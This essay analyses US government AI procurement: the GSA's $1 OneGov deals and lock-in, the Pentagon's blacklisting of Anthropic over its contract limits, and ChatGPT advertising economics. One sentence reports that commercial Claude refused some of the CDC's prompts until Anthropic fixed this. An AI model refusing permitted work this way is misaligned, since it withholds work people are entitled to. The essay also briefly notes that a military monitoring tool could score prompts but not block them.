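In the summer of 2025, AI providers began selling to the US government, one of the largest software buyers, for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, arranged the deals under OneGov, a programme it had started that April so that the government could buy software once for everyone instead of agency by agency.

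### What agencies got for a dollar

GSA (2025) announced the first AI deal on 6 August. For $1, an agency could give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for a year, with training and 60 days of unlimited use of the most advanced models. Six days later GSA announced a $1 offer for Claude, open to all three branches of government. On 21 August it added Google's Gemini for Government, a package of AI and cloud services, at $0.47 per agency. Elon Musk's company xAI then offered its Grok models for $0.42, GSA's lowest price up to that point.

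Before the first deal, the government's contract price for ChatGPT was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 10,000 employees would have paid $1.91 million a year. Reports differ on whether Claude cost $1 per agency or, as *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) describes it, $1 per user. Even at $1 per user, the same agency would have paid $10,000.

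The ChatGPT and Claude offers covered products that employees use directly, but apparently not the API. Anthropic announced a new agreement in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) and said the discount applied to every product, including the API, "for the first time". An agency building a model into its own software during the first year therefore presumably paid normal rates.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million employees access, according to Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for IT products (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). If each order cost a dollar, the providers took in about $120 in total.

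### Prices after the first year

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026. As late as August, agencies could find little information about what would follow. Carahsoft, which resells much of this software to the government, said on its website that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price. It listed tiers by number of users for ChatGPT and gave no renewal terms for Claude.

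GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence") listed these prices on 25 November:

| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
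| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by usage, with no minimum. OpenAI also waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month, and both companies extended their discounts to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's agreement makes about 23 million people eligible, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Google had extended its offer at the old price by the time GSA updated the page. Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported that agencies would also have to pay for USAi, GSA's own, previously free AI platform.

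The new prices are much higher than $1. If federal employees used Claude as much as corporate employees without Claude Code, whose use costs less than $75 a month on average, the 40% discount would bring the cost to less than $45 a month each. An agency with 10,000 employees could then pay as much as $5.4 million a year. Its bill would also be hard to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites warnings from Gartner and Forrester that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost and that buyers can't easily see how providers count tokens.

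At least one large department decided that it needed to keep its chatbot. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, with 12 days of the offer left, HHS announced that it intended to buy Claude without competition for a limited period while it prepared an open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department considered Claude the only tool that met its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

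Jessica Tillipman, who runs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence. Other chatbots also meet the ordinary needs HHS described. But moving tens of thousands of people to another product in the less than two weeks the department had would have been difficult even if the two products were identical.

The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, did change supplier. Its staff chatbot, Elsa, ran on Claude until early 2026, when the agency began moving it to Gemini because the Trump administration had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The move is therefore weak evidence about the effect of price, but it shows that an agency can replace the model inside a chatbot when it has to. FDA staff still use Elsa, whereas a change of supplier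 at HHS would have required staff to learn a new product.

### How lock-in works over two years

The economist Paul Klemperer explained in a series of papers in the 1980s why a seller might charge almost nothing at first. When customers find it expensive or difficult to leave, each new customer is worth more than the first sale, so sellers compete hard for new customers and charge them more later.

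Suppose any provider spends $100 a year to serve one employee, and moving the employee to another provider would cost the agency $150 in retraining, lost work and new security checks. In the second year, a rival could offer to serve the employee at cost, for $100, but the agency would pay $250 in total because of the cost of moving. The current provider can therefore charge just under $250 and keep the customer, making a profit of about $150.

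Every provider expects this profit, so they compete for it in the first year. If one offers its service for $50, another can offer it free and still expect a profit over the two years. The bidding stops at a first-year price of minus $50, when the loss in year one equals the profit in year two. The winner pays the agency $50 to accept a service that costs $100 to provide. The agency then pays $250 in year two, which brings its total to $200. That is the cost of providing two years of service, so the agency loses nothing by being locked in.

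Providers rarely pay customers to take a product. If the lowest possible price is about $1, the agency pays $1 and then $250, a total of $251 for a service that costs the provider $200. The provider keeps the extra $51 because its rivals could not bid below the lowest price to compete for the contract.

Providers can get around the floor by adding free extras. OpenAI offered federal employees training and brought in Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help agencies introduce ChatGPT, according to *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). If this help is worth $51 to an agency, the agency is no worse off than in the first case. But some extras also make it harder to leave. Google's offer included free setup of secure environments on its cloud, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026). If this raised the agency's cost of switching providers from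 $150 to $200, the provider could charge $300 in the second year.

Lock-in can also hurt a buyer who compares only first-year prices. Suppose two providers both charge $1 in the first year, but leaving the first would cost $150 and leaving the second would cost $50. By the same reasoning, the agency will pay $251 over two years with the first and $151 with the second.

A buyer whose needs grow unexpectedly is in a similar position. If an agency builds so much of its work around the product that switching would cost $300 instead of $150, the provider can charge $400 in the second year, even though its first-year price was based on a switching cost of only $150. Even an agency that received the $50 payment would then have paid a net $350 for $200 worth of service.

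### Whether agencies are locked in

The price floor applied to the OneGov deals. The four companies charged between $0.42 and $1, so none could have won an agency's business by cutting its price further.

Agencies were also poorly protected against later price increases, which GSA expected, because the first-year offers did not commit the providers to a second-year price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected renewal prices to reflect actual use and the providers' costs. Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies should have obtained a second-year price before their staff came to depend on the tools, writing that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

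Anthropic says use of Claude at federal civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year. Under a flat price, this growth would have cost agencies nothing extra, but they now pay for each token.

It is less clear how difficult switching would be for an agency. Tillipman thinks the chatbots create little technical lock-in, since a question typed into one works in another. She sees habit as the problem, and told a webinar she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. Federal employees have saved projects and prompts too, and agencies have written guidance and training for particular products. Misner (2026) argues in *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow* that agencies and contractors struggled to leave Claude during the ban because they had built their procedures around its quirks.

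So far, agencies have not paid the premium that the model predicts for locked-in buyers. In the example, the provider charges $150 more than a new customer would pay elsewhere. OpenAI charges agencies 50% less than its normal token prices, and Anthropic charges them 40% less. These prices are probably still well above what the tokens cost to produce, but they are lower than what most companies pay.

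One reason is that rivals are still offering introductory prices. In the example, the rival charged $100 in the second year because that was its cost. If it instead offers its own $1 deal, switching costs the agency $151 in total, so the current provider can't charge more than that. The agency then pays at most $152 for two years of a service that costs $200 to provide. Google and xAI are now making such offers. HHS could have bought Gemini for $0.47 but chose to pay for Claude, which suggests that it placed a high value on not switching or simply preferred Claude.

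The current prices may also be another introductory offer. They end at the close of 2028 or in January 2029. By then, agencies will have discounted API access and will have built far more around these products, so leaving will probably cost more than it did after a year of using chat.

Until then the discount protects agencies only partly, because it is a percentage of a list price that the provider sets. But OpenAI and Anthropic charge many companies by the same list and would lose them if prices rose too far, which helps protect agencies too. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's terms, OpenAI also agreed to most-favoured pricing, which usually means that no comparable customer may get a better price. OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and the two will review progress after a year. GSA got much better terms than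 it had in 2025, with a price for 27 months and the information it will need to negotiate the next one.

### Lock-in with earlier software, and the rules against it

Microsoft's sales to the government fit the theory more closely. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical help and offered agencies a "free" security upgrade. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that agencies that installed the upgrade were effectively locked in, because switching to a competitor would have been difficult and expensive, and they then had to pay for costlier subscriptions. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only goal was to help agencies under attack.

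Security software is harder to replace than a chatbot because it connects to every device and account in an agency, and removing it leaves a gap that attackers can use. AI agents are becoming harder to replace too, because an agent that can open files, run programs and update records needs permissions throughout an agency's systems. Replacing one would be more like replacing Microsoft's security tools than switching chatbots.

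The Department of Veterans Affairs committed $4.7 billion to Microsoft over five years, according to *Uncle Sam's software sprawl*. That is $940 million a year, or about $2,100 for each of the department's roughly 450,000 employees. A department that size would pay any supplier a great deal, so the bill alone doesn't prove lock-in. The same article reports that agencies' prices for Microsoft Office 365 differ by as much as $200 per user, and that no agency can accurately match the software it buys to the software it uses. Without that information, an agency can't easily tell whether it is overpaying or credibly threaten to leave.

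The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has long covered "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover its losses through expensive follow-on contracts. The usual defence is to agree prices for later years at the start. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by making sure that they can take their data elsewhere. GSA cites the memorandum in support of the OneGov deals, although the $1 offers had no agreed second-year prices.

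Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI tools, almost immediately filed two protests against the deals with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts. Its complaints included lock-in, a lack of competition and failure to meet security requirements, Wakeman (2025) reported in *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*. It also objected that GSA had not set clear prices for later years, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, since a small company can't match a $1 price. But its objection about later prices was sound, and GSA's new agreements partly address it.

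In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agreed that agencies need better rights to test AI products and leave their suppliers, but argued that GSA had put too much into one clause, including politically motivated conditions on how models perform. GSA revised the draft, but Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected to parts of it in August, such as the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Excluding open-source models would work against the clause's purpose, because an agency that can run a model itself is harder for a supplier to lock in.

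### The case for cheap trials

GSA defends the $1 deals mainly by saying they let agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, said in GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT agreement that agencies had asked for this. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving the tools' value, FedScoop reports in *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

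A cheap trial can be worth having even if it leads to lock-in. Suppose an agency thinks a chatbot has a one in ten chance of being worth $300 a year per employee, and will otherwise be worthless. At $100 a year, the agency won't try it, because the expected benefit is only $50. The first year is worth $30 on average, and the chance to renew if the chatbot proves useful adds $20. At $1, the agency will try it. If the chatbot is useless, the agency drops it. If it is useful, the provider charges $250 in the second year, and the agency still gains $50. On average, the agency comes out $34 ahead per employee, compared with no gain without the trial.

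The trials also helped agencies estimate how much their staff would use AI, which they need to know to negotiate a sensible contract. Smeltzer said some agencies used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts.

GSA also made agreements with several competing AI companies. Agencies can compare their products, and a provider that raises its prices knows that its competitors already have agreements with GSA. If GSA had chosen one chatbot for the whole government, the other companies would have had little reason to keep offering low prices. The deals also made it easier for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to compete with Microsoft and Google, which already sold office software to the government. A newcomer's low initial price can weaken lock-in when it compensates buyers for the trouble of leaving an older supplier. The benefit went mainly to companies that could afford to sell for a dollar.

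### Taxpayers, users of public services and subscribers

GSA says that OneGov's AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees who gained access. That is around $9 for every federal income tax return. The real saving is probably much smaller, because agencies would never have bought AI for all these people at full price. The $400 figure is also more than twice the earlier ChatGPT price of $191, perhaps because some employees got more than one product. If an agency would have bought 1,000 licences at $191 but got 10,000 for $1, it saves about $191,000. The other 9,000 licences have some value, but less than $191 each, since the agency would not have bought them at that price.

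Taxpayers will now pay for use as it grows. Anthropic estimates that its 40% discount will save governments $1 billion, which implies that they would pay $1.5 billion by January 2029 for Claude use that would cost $2.5 billion at list prices. The value of this spending depends on what agencies do with Claude, and the evidence so far comes mainly from providers. OpenAI reports that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic reports that 71% of the 34 Utah state developers who tried Claude Code said they saved at least 20 hours in four weeks. Both groups used the tools by choice or in a trial, so the average employee would probably save less.

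People who use public services could benefit if AI helps agencies work through backlogs or fix security flaws faster. But unlike ChatGPT subscribers, they can't switch providers if the tool works badly. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, points to wrongful arrests and wrongful denials of benefits in earlier government uses of AI. She also warns that a breach at one provider could expose data from many agencies. These risks would exist at any price, but the $1 price matters because it spreads the tools faster than agencies can learn to check them.

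Taking the tools away could also put the public's personal data at risk. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency's access lapsed and a caseworker pasted a benefits claim into a free ChatGPT account, OpenAI could use the claimant's details for training, which it rules out for ChatGPT Enterprise.

The first-year deals probably cost ordinary subscribers very little. OpenAI had more than a million government users under its existing agreements. If each cost $5 a month to serve, like the light users in the earlier subscription example, the total would be about $60 million a year. OpenAI lost nearly twice that every day in the third quarter of 2026. It also could not easily have passed the cost on to subscribers, because they could have moved to Claude or Gemini if it raised their fees.

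Government use may matter more to subscribers now that agencies pay by the token. Anthropic collects 60 cents from an agency for tokens with a list price of $1. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance of the $200 Claude plan, worth about $8,000 at list prices, pays about 2.5 cents for the same tokens. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to serve the agency first when compute is short. For now, subscribers have little government business to compete with. The $1.5 billion implied by Anthropic's estimate is about $55 million a month, or 1% of what the company earned per month in the third quarter.

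## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

The US government also negotiates with AI providers over how it may use their models, and it can press them much harder on this than on price. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department tried to cut it off from every company that sells to the military.

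### From contract talks to a blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. It was the first leading AI model available on classified networks, through Amazon's cloud and the software company Palantir, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

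The military used a version of Claude called Claude Gov under looser rules than the public's. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

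In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

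Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Lawfare, a legal publication, counted only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

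| Measure | What it barred | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Federal agencies' use of any Anthropic product | Lin ruled against it on 27 August |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between Anthropic and companies that sell to the military | Lin ruled against it; the government conceded that no law allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252, a military purchasing law | Supplying Claude for the military's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin ruled against it |
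| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Use of Claude in the department's systems, by its staff or contractors | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Under section 3252, contractors could also use it to write software for military systems, though the department could forbid that separately.

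OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's post. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" to limit how the military used the models. Amodei, a competitor, called it "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. In principle, a technical layer can block a request, whereas contract terms like Anthropic's only give the supplier grounds to object afterwards. But the layer has to work inside the military's own systems. Claude Gov's monitoring tool scored prompts for risk but couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

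### How the threat reached beyond one contract

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. Most buyers can only threaten to withdraw their own money, and Anthropic could have afforded to lose that much. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

A buyer as large as the Pentagon can also threaten its suppliers' other customers. Suppose an aircraft maker earns $50 million a year in profit from military sales. It pays Anthropic $4 million a year for Claude, which is worth $1 million a year more to it than the next best model. If the Pentagon makes the company choose between Claude and military sales, it will drop Claude and lose $1 million rather than $50 million. Anthropic loses $4 million in sales, and the Pentagon spends nothing. If 500 contractors do the same, Anthropic loses $2 billion a year,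 20 times the most it could earn directly from the Pentagon.

Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the two-year contract. The company has since grown so quickly that $2 billion is only about 6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

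Read literally, Hegseth's announcement threatened much more than that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and nearly half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 went through their marketplaces. Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for its compute. Selling through vendors that customers already bought from had saved Anthropic from having to win over each customer itself, but it also meant that an order to a few companies could have cut off much of its business.

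The broad ban lasted 27 days before Lin suspended it. In that time more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The aircraft maker gives up Claude readily because a good substitute exists. If switching from Claude cost it $60 million, it would keep Claude and give up its military sales. Low switching costs protect buyers from lock-in, but they also make it easier for a government to punish a provider.

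The Pentagon itself found Claude harder to replace. In early March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, by early September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 11 September it expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's products by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

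### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges to designations under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the other measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

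On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so. The department had first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but it dropped that argument and relied instead on the risk that the company would tamper with a future version.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department's only risk analysis was four pages long and was dated the Monday after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the analysis told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the government was discussing joint work on Claude Mythos Preview. Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked, but ruled that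 it could not use a sabotage law to punish a supplier for speaking out.

The Washington court ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". That concern could apply to any provider, since all AI models are unpredictable to some degree. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the defence secretary exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

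Seventeen former national security officials from both parties, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, support the request and warn that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, but civilian agencies can use it.

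### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a critical system, because commanders then can't be sure what they can rely on. According to the department, Anthropic suggested in December that officials could call it when they needed an exception, which would be unworkable in a battle.

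This argument is weaker because the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Like Anthropic, the department was defending a principle.

On weapons, Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to attack without human supervision. Like a crane manufacturer's stated maximum load, this is a claim that the buyer can test. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. This is a political judgement, and the government has a stronger case that a supplier shouldn't make it.

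Anthropic is probably right about the law, however. Suppose an agency buys data on a million people and wants a short profile of each. At ten minutes per profile, the work would take 83 analysts a year. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, could do it for about $750 if it read 5,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each person. The cost of paying analysts used to limit this kind of surveillance even where the law allowed it.

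Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, argue that buying AI is replacing public lawmaking. When an agency writes a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and respond to comments, and career civil servants do most of the work. In a purchase, political appointees can settle the terms with a company in private. As agencies hand more decisions to AI, these terms increasingly determine what the government does. Goodwin and Salem worry that a company's resolve, rather than a law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude to run autonomous weapons. They want Congress to ban such uses or require the Pentagon to certify that it avoids them. Congress has set rules for purchasing before, when it restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies in the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year.

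The comparison with regulation is weaker for the military than for other agencies, because the law that requires public comment exempts military functions and contracts. Purchasing can also be more open than Goodwin and Salem suggest, since the General Services Administration took public comments on its draft AI clause. But their main point holds, because Congress could have settled both questions in public and did not.

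The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed Anthropic in court but argues that people's privacy should not depend on a chief executive's decisions. US border and immigration agencies already buy data drawn from people's phones and online advertising. A bill to stop the government from buying personal information passed the House in 2024 but failed in the Senate. Amodei agrees that this is "Congress's job".

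A company's promise is also weaker protection than a law. Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude, so it would have struggled to find out if the military broke the terms. Another company can offer different terms, as OpenAI did within hours. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, although agencies can break laws in secret too.

### Whether customers can discipline a provider

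Individuals who objected to OpenAI's agreement could cancel ChatGPT and subscribe to Claude for the same $20 a month. If the agreement was worth $100 million a year, the maximum for Anthropic's, losing about 417,000 subscribers would have offset that revenue. That is fewer than one in 200 of the 100 million paying users OpenAI reported in December.

Any cancellations in protest had no lasting effect on OpenAI's growth. Its consumer revenue rose by nearly half between the first quarter, which ended a month after the agreement, and the third, so new and returning customers soon more than made up for those who left. Anthropic's subscriptions gained only slightly as a share of its revenue. Quarterly totals could easily hide a few weeks of cancellations in March, so they don't show how many people switched.

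A cancellation also costs a provider less when compute is scarce, because the provider can sell the freed capacity to companies. It may even be better off without a heavy user. Programmers have extra influence through their employers' purchases, but the people who feel most strongly about military contracts may not be programmers.

Customers also had few alternatives if they wanted to avoid military work altogether. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Customers can't reward or punish companies for contract terms they don't know about. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March chose a company with two more limits in its military contract.

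The Pentagon knew the terms it wanted, set a deadline and could act as a single buyer, while subscribers would have had to organise. It still failed to change Anthropic's mind, so a provider can resist pressure from a much stronger customer if it is willing to accept the consequences. OpenAI and Google employees had another way to apply pressure. Some filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and their employers would find them much harder to replace than subscribers.

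### Individuals as users and as citizens

The dispute changed little for people using Claude or ChatGPT at home. It concerned a separate military version of Claude, and there is no sign that either company changed its consumer prices or usage limits because of it. Several agencies did block Claude for their staff, and a freelancer on a Pentagon project may still have to use another model for that work.

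Individual users would have faced a greater risk if the broad ban had lasted. If Anthropic had lost billions in sales, it would have had less money for the extra compute it bought in the third quarter. The government interrupted individuals' service more directly in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

The case also shows how much better governments can negotiate their terms than individual users can. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A biology student who gets a similar refusal usually has to accept it or try another model.

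As citizens, people have more at stake in these contracts and less choice. The government can buy location data about people who have never used an AI product, and cancelling a subscription would not remove anyone from that data. In January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract the department signs allow "any lawful use". Unless a supplier's software blocks a request, the law is therefore the only limit on using AI to analyse Americans' data, and it still allows the government to buy that data.

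## Other ways to pay for individual access: advertising, personal data and government deals

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and until 2026 OpenAI covered the cost of answering them with money from investors and paying customers. OpenAI now also sells advertising. Google and Meta had large advertising businesses before they had chatbots, so they have other reasons to serve people for free. A few governments have paid for their residents' access or considered doing so.

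### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI delayed advertising several times in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), and announced it on 16 January 2026. The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free and Go plans. The more expensive individual plans and the business and education plans have no ads.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out OpenAI's rules for ads. Ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer, and OpenAI promises that they don't influence it. Advertisers see totals, such as views and clicks, but not conversations. OpenAI doesn't show ads near topics such as health or politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18.

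The system picks an ad based on the current conversation, the person's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. OpenAI said in October that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the space, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Someone planning a kitchen with ChatGPT may mention their budget, the size of the room and the date they need it finished, none of which they would reveal by typing "kitchen fitters" into a search engine.

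OpenAI introduced Go abroad in August 2025 and brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, though it costs less in some countries, including India. Go subscribers get more messages, images and file uploads than free users. Willison noted at the time that Go could handle 32,000 tokens of conversation at once, the same as the $20 Plus plan and twice as much as the free one.

Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers have to move to Plus to avoid them, which costs another $144 a year. OpenAI says it will always offer a plan without ads but has not ruled out ads on other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

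Advertising revenue grew quickly over the year:

| Date in 2026 | Run-rate | Reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | More than 600 advertisers, in the US | Doolpa |
| End of August | $1 billion | About 20,000 advertisers, in more than 40 countries | OpenAI, The Information |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | More than 100,000 advertisers, in more than 80 countries (October) | EconoTimes, The Information |
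| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | | EconoTimes |

The March figures come from Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), the August figures from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the August and October advertiser counts from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the last two run rates at an industry event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The final figure is the least reliable guide to a normal month because Cyber Monday is one of the year's busiest online shopping days.

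Even at $3 billion a year, ads would bring in only about 6% of OpenAI's $50 billion annualized revenue. OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. On the generous assumption that ads earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from April to August, $2 billion in September and October, and $3 billion in November and December, the year's total would be only about $1.25 billion.

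OpenAI's 2030 target looks even harder to reach. The same Axios article cites a forecast by WPP Media, an advertising company, that ads in generative AI products will bring in $100 billion worldwide that year. OpenAI would need all of that money to meet its target, and Google is competing for it. The veteran technology writer John Battelle called OpenAI's August announcement "thirsty". In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) doubts that OpenAI is repeating Google's and Facebook's rise, though he thinks it hopes to.

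Advertisers' results are mixed so far. OpenAI cites an online shop that made three times as much in sales from its ads as it spent on them. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it lost money on the ads unless those customers buy again. Days before the August announcement, some advertising agencies said publicly that ChatGPT ads weren't performing for them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

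### What a free user earns and costs

According to Sacra, OpenAI expected to spend $14.1 billion on running its models in 2026. About 34% of that, or $4.8 billion, goes to serving free users, according to beyond10x's *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay, so about 900 million are on the free plan.

| | Before the holidays | After Cyber Monday |
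|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue per free user, per year | $2.22 | $3.33 |
| Cost of serving a free user, per year | $5.33 | $5.33 |
| Share of the cost that ads cover | 42% | 63% |

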